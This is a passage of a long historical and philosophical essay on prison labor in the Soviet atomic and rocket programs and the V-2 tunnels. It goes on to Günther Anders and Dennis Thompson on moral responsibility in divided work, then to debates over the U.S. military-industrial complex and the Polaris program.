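The Soviet Union mined no uranium until 1942. Its first mines were in the mountains of Central Asia, where donkeys carried out the ore 75 to 100 kilograms at a time. Volunteers would not go there, and at the end of 1944 the industry employed only about 500 people. Stalin handed the industry to Beria that December. By August 1945 the NKVD had 2,295 prisoners at work, chosen from various camps for their experience in mining, chemistry and technical trades. Output of concentrate rose from 7 tonnes in 1945 to 66 tonnes in 1947.

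The figures below come from Medvedev, who took many of them from a directory of the camps compiled with the Russian human rights society Memorial.

| Site | Purpose | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Mining and processing uranium ore | 7,210 of 18,000 workers in 1950 |
| Mayak, Urals | Making plutonium | 20,376 at the end of 1947 |
| Arzamas-16, central Russia | Designing and assembling bombs | More than 10,000 at the end of 1947 |
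| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | Enriching uranium | More than 18,000 in 1950–51 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26, Siberia | Making plutonium underground | 27,314 in January 1953 |

These counts add up to about 83,000, but they come from different years and leave out many smaller sites. The NKVD's industrial construction branch built most of the atomic plants. Tsepkalova (Цепкалова) reports in *Принудительный труд в контексте мобилизационной политики*, a Russian study of the branch, that its 13 camps held 103,000 prisoners at the end of 1945, some of whom were building steelworks and canals. She also finds that 140,000 prisoners were working on secret military construction of every kind in January 1949, about one in fourteen of the country's able-bodied prisoners.

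Tsepkalova repeats a much larger estimate, that the atomic program had more than 700,000 people in 1950 and over half were prisoners, but her source is another article by Medvedev, not an archive. The total is believable, since *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project* (Artemov and Vodichev, 2023), a review of a recent history by N. V. Melnikova, gives a similar one for the mid-1950s, including builders. The prisoners' share is doubtful, because it would mean at least 350,000 prisoners, two and a half times the number on all secret construction a year earlier. A figure of 100,000 to 150,000 at any one time fits the camp records better. The number who passed through over the years must have been larger, as with workers at Hanford and Oak Ridge, but nobody has a reliable count. The construction branch's archive was still closed when Tsepkalova wrote, and officials had disguised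 secret sites in their paperwork as coal mines or oil surveys.

Prisoners mostly dug foundations, cut tunnels and put up walls, while free engineers and operators installed and ran the equipment. When asked in 1989 whether the bomb project had used prison labor, Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's former deputy, replied, "On the very widest scale!" He added that prisoners had put up the building in Moscow that housed the first Soviet reactor.

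The line between prisoners and free workers was less clear on the building sites than in the laboratories. Military construction battalions worked beside the prisoners at Mayak, and many of the soldiers were former captives of the Germans whom their own government distrusted. One of them recalled that their conditions "differed little from the labour camps". The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes special camps that the authorities filled with these former captives. Counting only convicted prisoners therefore understates how many people could not leave.

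In January 1949 prisoners also had to do some of the operators' work. Mayak's first reactor had run for only a few months when its aluminum tubes corroded and leaked water into the graphite. The country did not have enough uranium to drop the load into the cooling pond and start again with fresh fuel, so Beria, Vannikov, Kurchatov and Beria's deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin decided to save it. Over 39 days, the plant's male staff and thousands of prisoners took out 39,000 highly radioactive uranium blocks to sort them by hand and reuse the good ones. Kurchatov sorted blocks himself and received a heavy dose. Medvedev is sure that more people died than at Chernobyl, but no one has figures for the prisoners.

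Prisoners who finished their sentences were a security risk because they knew where the secret project was. In December 1948 the interior ministry ordered 2,000 people freed from work at Arzamas-16 to go to a special camp in the far northeast. More than 5,000 former prisoners and construction soldiers arrived there from secret sites in 1949, and by 1952 over 10,000 were living under guard on three-year contracts. Officials began to release them only in 1954. Because of secrecy, the state could not let go even the laborers it could most easily replace, though workers who are replaceable in Mumford's sense should be easy to dismiss.

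Soviet mines could not supply enough uranium, and at the beginning of 1953 almost half the uranium for the newer reactors came from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia and from Wismut, a Soviet-run company in East Germany. Medvedev says the main workers at both were German prisoners of war, nearly 50,000 of them in 1948, and interned German civilians. He probably overstates the role of captives at Wismut, where East German labor offices drafted civilians at first and the company later attracted workers with high wages and extra food. Its workforce passed 100,000 around 1950. Jáchymov relied more on captives, first Germans and then, after the Communist takeover of 1948, Czechoslovak political prisoners.

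### The prison bureaus and Sergei Korolev

A sharashka was a prison laboratory or design bureau staffed by arrested scientists and engineers. The secret police opened the first ones around 1930. In a former convent at Suzdal, they put about 19 specialists in plague and tularemia to work on biological weapons. According to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, imprisoned architects in Leningrad helped design the secret police's headquarters, and a later bureau inside Kresty prison designed artillery.

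The best-known bureau belonged to Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, whom the police arrested in 1937. They had him list the engineers he needed and then looked for them in the camps. Staff were locked in at night, and police officers supervised their work. The food was far better than in any camp. In *The First Circle*, a novel based on Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's own years in a sharashka near Moscow, professors get forty grams of butter a day and engineers get twenty. A successful design could bring early release. Tupolev went free in 1941, soon after his new bomber had flown, while Solzhenitsyn fell out with his superiors and was sent to a camp in Kazakhstan. Unlike most people at Oak Ridge, the engineers knew what they were making, but they could die for refusing to make it.

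Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space program, was held in both a labor camp and prison design bureaus. He was 31 and working at a Moscow rocket institute when the police arrested him in June 1938. They had already shot the institute's director and chief engineer and jailed its best engine designer, Valentin Glushko. Interrogators had statements against Korolev from his colleagues, reportedly including Glushko. A court sentenced him to ten years, and in 1939 he reached a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far northeast, where he developed scurvy and lost many of his teeth. His mother and two famous aviators asked for a review, and at the end of the year the authorities recalled him to Moscow. A second hearing reduced his sentence to eight years, and the authorities sent him to Tupolev's prison bureau. In 1942 he moved to another in Kazan, where he worked on rocket engines under Glushko, who was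 still a prisoner too.

Stalin's government released both men in the summer of 1944. A year later it sent Korolev to Germany to study captured rockets, and in August 1946 it made him chief designer of long-range missiles. The state did not formally declare him innocent until the spring of 1957. That October, his R-7 rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite.

Shevyrin, in *Unknown Pages of Scientists' Courts Special Design Offices*, credits imprisoned specialists in the Urals with important wartime inventions, and Tupolev designed a good bomber while he was a prisoner. But the police had already killed many other specialists. Khlevnyuk, in *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, puts the death sentences between August 1937 and November 1938 at almost 700,000 and notes that many of the dead were skilled workers and specialists, whom the camps' building projects always lacked.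 Korolev was saved from the Kolyma camps by a transfer to a sharashka run by the same ministry that had sent him to Kolyma.

Few of the bomb's leading physicists worked in prison laboratories, but prisoners did work for the program at a laboratory in Sungul, in the Urals, where they and Germans studied the effects of radiation. The NKVD brought the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky there from a camp where he had nearly starved to death.

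### The rocket that prisoners assembled

Korolev went to Germany to study the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. British bombers hit its research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in August 1943, and the SS moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in the Harz mountains. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp worked there. The first to arrive enlarged the tunnels and slept in them for months with little water or fresh air. Later arrivals assembled the missiles beside German civilian employees, and guards hanged prisoners they suspected of sabotage.

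The SS sent about 60,000 people to Mittelbau-Dora and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. V-2 attacks killed roughly 5,000 people. Not every prisoner in the camp system worked on the V-2, but even if only half the deaths resulted from building it, that is about twice the number killed in the attacks.

The engineers knew that the factory used prisoners. Wernher von Braun, the V-2's technical director, visited the tunnels, and in August 1944 he wrote that he had gone to the Buchenwald concentration camp to look for qualified prisoners. Arthur Rudolph ran production underground. After the war, the U.S. Army brought both men to America with more than a hundred colleagues. Von Braun's team later developed the Saturn V moon rocket, and Rudolph managed the program. Rudolph left the country in 1984 and gave up his U.S. citizenship under an agreement that spared him a court case over his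 role in the tunnel factory.

The Soviets got the tunnels and many of the less senior engineers. Korolev, who had been a prisoner until 1944, helped to reconstruct the V-2, which other prisoners had died making. The first Soviet ballistic missile, the R-1, was a close copy of it. In October 1946 Soviet troops put Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to von Braun, and more than a hundred other rocket specialists on trains to the Soviet Union. Most of them worked on an island in a lake, where they answered questions and drew up designs but took little part in Korolev's own projects. They went home in the 1950s.

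The same engineers later built larger and more reliable rockets in Alabama with employees who could resign, which shows that nothing in the design required slaves. The comparison does not measure how much the use of prisoners slowed production or lowered quality, because in Alabama the engineers also had peace, more money and years of further research. Germany used prisoners because its free workers were at the front and the SS had prisoners to offer.

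### What force achieved

Medvedev concludes that the camps, more than the spies or the scientists, explain why the Soviet Union built its atomic industry so quickly. The evidence on productivity seems to contradict him. In January 1941 a worker on a camp construction site did about 23 rubles' worth of work a day, compared with 45 rubles at civilian ministries. Tsepkalova reports that the branch that later built the atomic plants did even worse than the camps as a whole. In 1951 and 1952 more than a quarter of the prisoners on piecework missed their targets, even though the government had begun paying them wages by then.

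Both claims can be true, because the camps supplied workers who could be moved quickly. Beria could send 10,000 people to an empty site in the Urals within weeks, without building them houses or getting their consent. This mattered greatly in a country that had just lost more than twenty million people in the war. But free workers had built Hanford's first reactor in about a year, while Mayak's started up in June 1948, two years after the first large group of prisoners arrived. The method therefore did not depend on prisoners, though a poor and devastated country might have needed several more years without them. Khlevnyuk adds that cheap labor tempted the government into projects it never properly assessed, such as an unfinished Arctic railway that cost 3.3 billion rubles and on which many people died. The bomb project was unusual in having a clear purpose and people who could tell whether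 the work was right.

Espionage also saved time, which historians commonly estimate at a year or two. Thanks largely to Fuchs, the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. But espionage could not replace Soviet physicists. Beria suspected that both the spies and the scientists might be deceiving him, so someone had to repeat the calculations. PBS recounts that when Kurchatov showed him the first working reactor, Beria watched the needle run off the scale and asked, "Is that all?" In 1951 the physicists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, gives much of the credit to the strength of Soviet physics before the war.

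The government also brought in German nuclear scientists because it was short of trained people and facilities, as the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* explains. Melnikova rates their contribution as minimal, though Germans helped develop the centrifuges that later enriched Soviet uranium.

Because Beria could not do the physics himself, he had to treat the physicists carefully. Artemov and Vodichev report that recruiters usually tried to persuade scientists and offered them privileges, and issued a compulsory order only if a reluctant candidate was indispensable. Recruiters overlooked arrested relatives, foreign connections and even criminal records when they needed someone, much as Groves had overlooked Oppenheimer's file. They also tried to keep Jews out, but made exceptions for people with the right skills. Scientists who succeeded received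 prizes and country houses. In February 1950 the interior ministry told its construction branch to build 17 furnished dachas and a mansion for the bomb's creators. The branch relied on prisoners, so prisoners very likely built these houses.

Kapitsa's dispute with Beria shows how far a physicist could go in criticizing the project's leadership. Kapitsa had worked for years at Cambridge and was a friend of Western scientists. In the autumn of 1945 he wrote to Stalin that the project should look for a cheaper path of its own instead of copying the Americans, and that Beria behaved like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He asked to leave the Special Committee and invited Stalin to show Beria the letter. Stalin released him from the committee that December. Stalin reportedly told Beria that he would remove Kapitsa but that Beria was not to touch him. Kapitsa lost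 his institute the next summer and spent the following years doing experiments at his dacha outside Moscow.

Rotblat had left Los Alamos a year earlier with a false accusation in his file and went on to a university post in Liverpool. Kapitsa's penalty was much harsher, though less so than the difference between the two governments would suggest. His fame probably protected him, since an unknown engineer who had insulted Beria in writing could not have expected to spend his punishment at a dacha.

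The years after Stalin's death in March 1953 are the best test of whether the program needed the camps. His successors arrested Beria in June and shot him in December. They released prisoners in large numbers, cancelled many of the camps' building projects and transferred most of the rest to civilian ministries. Scientists gained more freedom to leave the closed cities, and some prominent ones did. The nuclear industry replaced them with younger staff and university graduates, and it called for volunteers instead of ordering people to come. The Soviet stockpile kept growing rapidly. Some prisoners remained, and the camp system at Krasnoyarsk-26 began to change completely only in 1963. But by then the industry could expand without the kind of forced labor Stalin had used, which had mattered most for the first plants.

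### Two moon programs and no commander

The rocket program had powerful patrons, but no one ever had the authority over it that Beria had over the bomb program. Korolev's bureau competed with those of Mikhail Yangel, who built missiles in Ukraine, and Vladimir Chelomei, who had hired Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son. Glushko's bureau made most of the large engines, so the others depended on him.

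Rivalry can be useful to a central planner. In 1949 Stalin approved a second set of atomic plants in Siberia, which would survive an attack on the first and, in Medvedev's view, ensured competition between them. Stalin chose that duplication himself, whereas the rocket bureaus competed because each had its own patrons and no leader was willing to settle the argument between them for long.

Korolev wanted his moon rocket, the N1, to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen. Glushko thought a very large oxygen engine would take too long to develop and insisted on propellants that could be stored at room temperature, which Korolev considered too toxic for carrying people. Neither gave way, and no one above them imposed a decision. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer with little experience of rockets, who could offer only fairly small engines. The N1's first stage therefore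 needed thirty of them.

The Soviet leadership ordered a moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had set the American goal. It assigned the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the moon, with a different rocket and spacecraft, to Chelomei. After Khrushchev fell from power that October, the leadership gave Korolev a share of Chelomei's mission too. The Soviet command economy was paying for two lunar programs, while the United States had one, despite its elections and lobbying contractors.

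Korolev died during surgery in January 1966. To save time and money, his successor, Vasily Mishin, did without a stand for firing all thirty of the N1 rocket's first-stage engines together, so each complete stage was first tested at launch. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. The second attempt destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the moon.

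Kuznetsov had better engines ready by 1974, and Mishin wanted to try again. That May the leadership dismissed Mishin and gave Korolev's old bureau to Glushko, who stopped the N1 almost immediately. The Soviets also started late and spent much less than the Americans, so the quarrel doesn't explain the whole failure. But a system with one effective commander would have chosen a fuel in the early 1960s and made Korolev and Glushko accept it.

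Stalin's atomic program did have such a commander, so central command was possible in the Soviet Union. But it depended on Stalin making the bomb his first priority and on the fear that he and Beria inspired. Khrushchev and his successors had less power over their designers and less interest in the moon, and the designers bargained with them. Even when the N1 was scrapped, Kuznetsov stored dozens of his remaining engines in a warehouse instead of destroying them as ordered. In 2013, two of them, refurbished by an American company, powered a commercial rocket launched from Virginia.

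## Who is responsible when everyone does a small part?

Few people would blame the prisoners who dug Mayak's foundations for the bombs that came out of it. The half million or so Americans who worked on the Manhattan Project are a harder case. Most of them could have left, but hardly any did enough alone to feel responsible for Hiroshima. The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jew who fled the Nazis, spent years in the United States and settled in Vienna, thought that organizing work this way had changed the foundations of morality. His main book, often cited in English as *The Obsolescence of Man*, came out in German in 1956, with a second volume in 1980. Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* notes that its first full English translation is recent. Public Discourse (2026) reviewed it under the title *The Obsolescence of the Human*.

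### What people can make and what they can imagine

Anders argued that industrial technology let people produce effects they could not picture, let alone feel. People had previously taken it for granted that imagination outruns reality, and had pictured themselves flying centuries before engineers built an aircraft. Anders's term for this reversal is the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods for humanity. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* also translates his German word as "gradient", which may convey his meaning better because he thought that different human abilities reach their limits at different points. In a 1957 essay reprinted in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), he roughly estimated that a person can at best repent of one murder and may be able to imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without any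 difficulty.

Anders called effects that are too large for a person to take in "supraliminal", by contrast with subliminal stimuli, which are too faint to notice. Horror and pity normally hold people back from killing, and he concluded that a deed too large to arouse them meets less resistance than a small one. For example, someone who could never strangle a neighbor might release a bomb over a city.

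Divided labor makes the problem worse. A person who machines a valve or reports the weather over a target is only "acting with" others, in Anders's phrase, and may never see the result. People also learn at work that every problem belongs to some specialist. Anders thought a rule against meddling in other people's fields soon becomes permission not to worry about them, until even nuclear war seems the business of politicians and generals. In a 1982 introduction quoted on the website Aphelis, he wrote that the gap made another Hiroshima probable, not merely possible.

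Anders's remedy was to "widen your moral fantasy", by which he meant deliberately stretching the imagination until it could grasp what people were doing. He said little about how to do this, apart from urging readers to make themselves as afraid as the danger warranted. He also gave advice that is easier to use, which applied Immanuel Kant's moral test to tools. Kant had told people to act only on principles they could accept as a law for everyone. A senior atomic official who searched his conscience in the usual way would find nothing very wicked in it, so Anders wanted him to look at what his weapons do to people and ask whether he could adopt that as his own principle.

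Anders based his argument on introspection and a few striking cases, and it doesn't fit well with what happened on August 10, 1945, when Truman halted the atomic bombing. Truman can't have pictured another 100,000 deaths one by one, but the number alone apparently horrified him. Still, he had not reacted this way to the plans, only after the bombs had destroyed two cities.

### The Hiroshima pilot

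In 1959 Anders read in *Newsweek* about a former Air Force major, Claude Eatherly. On August 6, 1945, Eatherly flew a weather plane ahead of the bomber and reported that conditions over Hiroshima were good enough for the attack. After the war he forged a check, broke into two post offices and held up small shops, at least once running away without the money. *The Hiroshima Pilot Who Became a Symbol of Antinuclear Protest*, by the political scientist Anne Harrington, describes how Eatherly's psychiatrist told a court that guilt over Hiroshima had driven him to seek punishment. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Harrington says that Eatherly was the only one of the 90 men who flew on the two atomic missions to express remorse publicly.

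Anders wrote to Eatherly that June at a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. He said technology had made it possible to use people "like screws in a machine" in actions they would reject if they could imagine the effects, which left them "guiltlessly guilty". He thought Eatherly had committed his crimes to get the punishment that the country refused him, since punishing him would have meant calling Hiroshima a crime. At Anders's suggestion, Eatherly sent a message asking the people of Hiroshima to forgive him. Thirty young women scarred by the bomb replied that they considered him a victim of war too.

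In January 1961 a Texas jury committed Eatherly to the hospital. Anders responded with an open letter to President Kennedy that compared the case to the Dreyfus affair, in which the French army imprisoned an innocent officer. Eatherly and Anders published their correspondence later that year.

In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie challenged this account, arguing that Eatherly was troubled by disappointment rather than guilt. Huie saw him as a vain man who had missed the main part of the mission, returned to ordinary life and discovered that odd crimes brought attention without much punishment. According to Time's *Atom-Age Martyr*, Eatherly came to enjoy the fuss and added to the legend with claims such as having taken part in the raid on Nagasaki. Anders had passed this claim on to Kennedy as fact.

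Another journalist, Ronnie Dugger, knew Eatherly personally and gave a kinder account in 1967. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, a review of all three books, judges that Dugger refuted much of Huie's explanation of the crimes. Dugger thought Eatherly's work for peace came from a mixture of vanity and real concern, and did not doubt that Eatherly had been insane at times. Dugger's portrait is the most believable of the three, although nobody can now say how much Hiroshima contributed to the breakdown.

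Anders deserves some blame for the confusion, because he made Eatherly a symbol without having met him. The journalist Robert Jungk, who wrote the foreword to the letters, was no more careful. He recalled a rumor that one of the Hiroshima airmen had entered a monastery and called it "more true than reality", although the man had become the director of a chocolate factory.

Anders's diagnosis that people can do enormous harm without feeling much doesn't depend on Eatherly's guilt, which may have been mostly invented. The other airmen are better evidence. Joe Stiborik, the radar operator on the plane that dropped the bomb, said that to him it was just a bigger bomb. Paul Tibbets, the plane's pilot, told an interviewer in 1989 that he had decided the morality of dropping it "was not my business", and that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because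 most of the crews believed they had saved American lives by making an invasion unnecessary. They may have felt little remorse because they had weighed the deaths and thought them justified, rather than because they couldn't imagine them.

Anders told Eatherly that because one former "screw" had recovered his conscience, others must be able to do the same. Without Eatherly, Anders loses his evidence for this claim and needs another example of someone who became able to imagine what he had helped to do.

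### Three workers and a substitute

Anders wrote as though divided labor removed responsibility unless someone had the courage to take it up again. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson disagreed. When many officials each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it, a difficulty he named the "problem of many hands." Thompson (1980) rejected two common answers, that the person at the top is responsible for everything and that the whole group is. He preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

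The difficulty appears even in a tiny organization. Suppose making the uranium for a bomb takes three jobs at a plant. Ann feeds in the material, Ben controls the machine and Carl collects the product. Dana is trained and willing to do any one of these jobs. If Ann, Ben or Carl refuses to work, Dana steps in and the plant finishes on time. Each of the three can therefore say truthfully that refusing would have changed nothing. But if any two refuse, one job goes undone and there is no bomb.

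On the usual test, a person causes an outcome only if it would not have happened without their action. Ann, Ben and Carl all fail this test because Dana would have replaced any of them, so the test implies that nobody caused the bomb, even though it was built. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) instead asks whether a person's action would have been necessary if nobody else had been ready to do the same thing. Without Dana, each of the three jobs would have been necessary, so Ann, Ben and Carl all helped to cause the bomb, while Dana, who was willing but never worked on it, did not.

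The example also shows that a refusal can matter even if it does not stop the work. When Ann refuses, the only substitute takes her place. Nobody is then left to replace Ben, so his choice decides whether the bomb is built.

In a real organization, people may be responsible for different parts of what happened. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish this fragmented responsibility from a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible. Responsibility for the bombing of Hiroshima looks fragmented. The Interim Committee advised on the target and against a warning, the physicists made the weapon work, and Truman let the plan proceed. Thompson advises describing outcomes this specifically, because "who destroyed Hiroshima?" is a much harder question than "who advised against a warning?" He admits that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can be far greater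 than all the individual faults put together.

### Ignorance, replacement and orders

Ignorance is the best excuse for someone who helped to cause a disaster, if the person neither chose it nor could reasonably have avoided it. The dial operators at Oak Ridge easily meet this condition because their employer had misled them. Truman does not, even if he sincerely thought the target was purely military, because he had been so reluctant to read about the bomb. Thompson argues that to be responsible, an official need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that a mistake of that kind was likely. Truman should have expected to misunderstand the target if he did not read about the bomb.

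The excuse that someone else would have done it is logically flawed because the substitute could make the same excuse, and so could the next person in line, until nobody is left to hold responsible. It also fails if no real substitute exists. Oppenheimer would have been harder to replace at Los Alamos than an operator at Oak Ridge, so the excuse was weakest for some of the people who best understood what they were making.

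How far orders excuse someone depends on what other choices they had. Thompson observes that when officials say they had no choice, they usually mean that they disliked all their choices, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. People in these programs had very different choices. A physicist at Los Alamos could resign and go back to a university. An airman who refused to fly faced military discipline, and an engineer in a Soviet prison bureau could be sent back to a camp where he might die. Orders are therefore a poor excuse for the physicist but a very good one for the engineer.

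Anders refused to accept such excuses. In his letter to Kennedy he quoted Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps and called himself a little cog in the machinery. Anders wrote that Eatherly was Eichmann's opposite because he would not hide behind the machine, and that morally there was no such thing as mere "co-acting". This seems to contradict Anders's first letter to Eatherly, in which he wrote that Eatherly was only a screw and not at fault.

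The two letters are consistent if a person can be blameless for an act and still have to live with having done it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams later described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would reassure him, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret". Eatherly described something like it to Dugger in 1961. He knew another pilot would have given the same report, and he still felt the act was his. Even if he exaggerated, the feeling he described was reasonable for a man in his position.

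### Not knowing, and knowing but going on

Anders wrote about workers who didn't know what they were making and scientists who knew. He described both groups in almost the same terms, as people who could not grasp the effects of their work. But the two groups failed to object for different reasons.

Secrecy is enough to explain why the operators at Oak Ridge didn't object to the bomb. They had never heard of it, so a better imagination wouldn't have helped. They could have objected if they had been told the truth, but that doesn't mean many would have quit. Most people at Hanford stayed after August 1945, when they knew what they were making.

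Secrecy can't explain why Richard Feynman worked on the bomb, because he knew what he was helping to build. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, he recalled that nearly everyone at the laboratory celebrated after the test in New Mexico. He sat on the end of a jeep and beat drums. His colleague Robert Wilson was moping and said they had made a terrible thing. Feynman explained that they had all started for a good reason, but the hard work had become exciting and, unlike Wilson, he and the others had stopped thinking. Soon after the war, in a New York restaurant, he began to work out how much of the city a bomb like the one used on Hiroshima would flatten. For a while, whenever he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy, because it would only be destroyed.

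Feynman showed the Promethean gap even though he could do the arithmetic. More information would not have stopped him, because he already had it. He is also a better example than Eatherly of someone whose imagination caught up with his work. But his story suggests that Anders was partly wrong about the cause. Feynman could picture a ruined city once he had time to look out of a window, so the earlier obstacle was his absorption in an interesting problem, not a fixed limit of the human mind. If so, Anders's demand that people exercise their imagination is more reasonable than his theory implies, and a pause in the work might have done as much good as the exercise.

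### People who refused, and people in charge

Some people did refuse, which is a problem for a theory about what human beings in general cannot do. Rotblat left Los Alamos, and in 1957 eighteen West German nuclear physicists declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Anders knew some of the eighteen and admired them, but he didn't expect most scientists to follow. In the summer of 1959, Eatherly asked him whether physicists could give up their "first love", science, for the sake of conscience. Anders replied that some might, but that scientists were usually no better than other people. He therefore wanted to change public opinion until anyone who worked on atomic weapons felt surrounded by hostility. He pointed out that most people who don't kill an irritating neighbor are held back by fear of breaking a taboo, not by love of humanity.

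This reply is sensible, but it considerably weakens the case for training the moral imagination. A taboo restrains people without broadening their imaginations. If a taboo is enough to stop them, such training is one remedy among several and perhaps not the most practical.

Another remedy is to make responsibility part of somebody's job. Thompson argues that after a disaster, investigators should look for the people who had the power to change a faulty organization and failed to use it. He also argues that the organization should then name people who must watch for such faults and take the blame if they don't. He criticizes the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for declining to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later said that naming people would have broken up the commission.

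The Georgia Review's *Hell and Reason* points out that the closest Truman came to ordering the atomic bombing was approving a press release, which a telephone company executive had written in advance with the name of the city left blank. But his office gave him alone the power to stop the attack, so he was responsible for letting it go ahead, whatever he felt or imagined.

Anders distrusted relying on overseers because he thought no one was competent to decide about the possible end of the world. He called politicians and generals who claimed the question for themselves "Clerics of the Apocalypse", and thought everyone else had an equal right to object. But an overseer doesn't need a better imagination than other people. In May 1945, it would have helped to have someone whose job was to ask whether the work should continue after Germany surrendered. Thompson sees another difficulty because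 overseers need to be independent of an organization and also know it well, but people usually learn about an organization by depending on those inside it. Secrecy makes this worse because the people under scrutiny decide what the overseer may see. Stimson and Groves, for example, could choose what to show the congressmen who visited Oak Ridge.

The most serious complaint about Anders is that he excuses leaders. In the 1957 essay he wrote that the people who control the bomb are as unable to grasp it as everyone else, and that this is "certainly not their fault". If technology has outgrown every human mind, a president is no more to blame than a clerk. But Anders did not write about actual presidents this way. He never forgave Truman for saying on a birthday, when asked about his regrets, that he should have married earlier. He wrote to Kennedy that Hiroshima had apparently been too big to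 enter so small a mind.

If people cannot imagine the effects of what they are able to make, which Anders calls the Promethean gap, he can't fault Truman for a lack of imagination. In the same essay, he makes a better charge against leaders, that they claim a monopoly on judgment and tell everyone else that they have no right even to be afraid. A leader may be unable to picture a hundred thousand deaths, but keeping other people from arguing about them is an ordinary act with an ordinary motive. The intelligence chief who forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos knew what he was doing, so the Promethean gap does not excuse him.

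## Were American weapons programs commanded or bargained into being?

Anders accused leaders of telling everyone else that they had no right to judge the arms race. President Dwight Eisenhower, however, told television viewers on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office, that only "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" could keep the country's defense machinery in line with its peaceful goals. Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had had no arms industry. Now three and a half million people worked directly in defense, and the country spent more on its military each year than all its corporations earned in net income.

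In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, Eisenhower cautioned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", and feared that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Conversely, he worried that universities living on federal contracts would lose their independence. Herbert York later recalled asking him which scientists he had in mind, and Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun and Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb.

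Eisenhower called the need for an arms industry "imperative", and his phrase "sought or unsought" allows for influence that nobody planned. *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury, 2024) reports that a late draft said "military-industrial-congressional" and that he cut "congressional" to avoid scolding the legislature. The longer phrase would have been more accurate, since Congress supplied the money and its members had factories and bases at home to look after.

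### Three accounts of who was in charge

The sociologist C. Wright Mills had described something similar in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that power in America was concentrated at the top of three hierarchies, the federal government, the large corporations and the military, whose leaders knew one another and together made the decisions that had national consequences. Mills thought the military had gained the most, because politicians and executives had come to judge their own affairs by "military definitions of reality". He knew that lobbyists and legislators bargained, but he placed them at the middle levels of power, where they settled smaller matters. Mills's defenders could use this distinction to dismiss any example of bargaining unless they said beforehand which matters were large, and the choice of a nuclear missile is surely one of those.

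In the historian Walter McDougall's account, the state was in charge. In *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), he defined technocracy as "the institutionalization of technological change for state purposes". Governments had always bought inventions, but a technocracy sets a goal and pays for the research to reach it. McDougall thought the Soviet Union was the first technocracy and that the United States became one after Sputnik, a change that Eisenhower resisted and his successors enthusiastically supported.

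Pluralists think no one is in charge of American weapons programs. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, explains weapons by a shifting balance among the companies that build them, the services that use them and the legislators who pay for them. In 1981 the defense analyst Gordon Adams had described nearly the same participants as an "iron triangle" closed to outsiders. Salisbury finds the triangle too rigid, because its members change. Universities gained influence in the 1980s, the biggest contractors in the 2000s and technology firms in the 2010s. She also argues that waste and duplication show there is no deliberate plan. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union planned extensively and was still wasteful.

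The three accounts lead to different expectations about particular weapons. If Mills or McDougall is right, people at the top should make the important choices and the services should carry them out. If the pluralists are right, there should be duplicate programs, compromises, and programs that survived because they had influential supporters.

### How Polaris won support

Polaris was a nuclear missile that a submerged submarine could fire. Many admirals did not want it because they expected it to take money from their budget for ships. The chief of naval operations, Arleigh Burke, backed it anyway, and in late 1955 the Navy created a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn, separate from the bureaus that normally bought weapons. At first Raborn had to share the Army's Jupiter, a large missile whose liquid fuel would have been dangerous in a submarine. In 1956 Teller predicted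 that much lighter warheads would be ready within a few years, and the Navy used his forecast to win permission for a smaller, solid-fueled missile of its own. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960.

Raborn could not order Congress or the rest of the Navy to support him. In *The Polaris System Development*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972) described how Raborn's office persuaded them. It set Polaris apart from Air Force bombers by stressing that an enemy could not find a submarine. It brought in possible critics, such as university scientists, as advisers and contractors. It accepted modest goals, including a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first version instead of the target of 1,500. It also became famous for its management.

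That fame rested on PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Staff divided the work into steps and asked engineers for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate of how long each step would take. They combined the three in a formula:

expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

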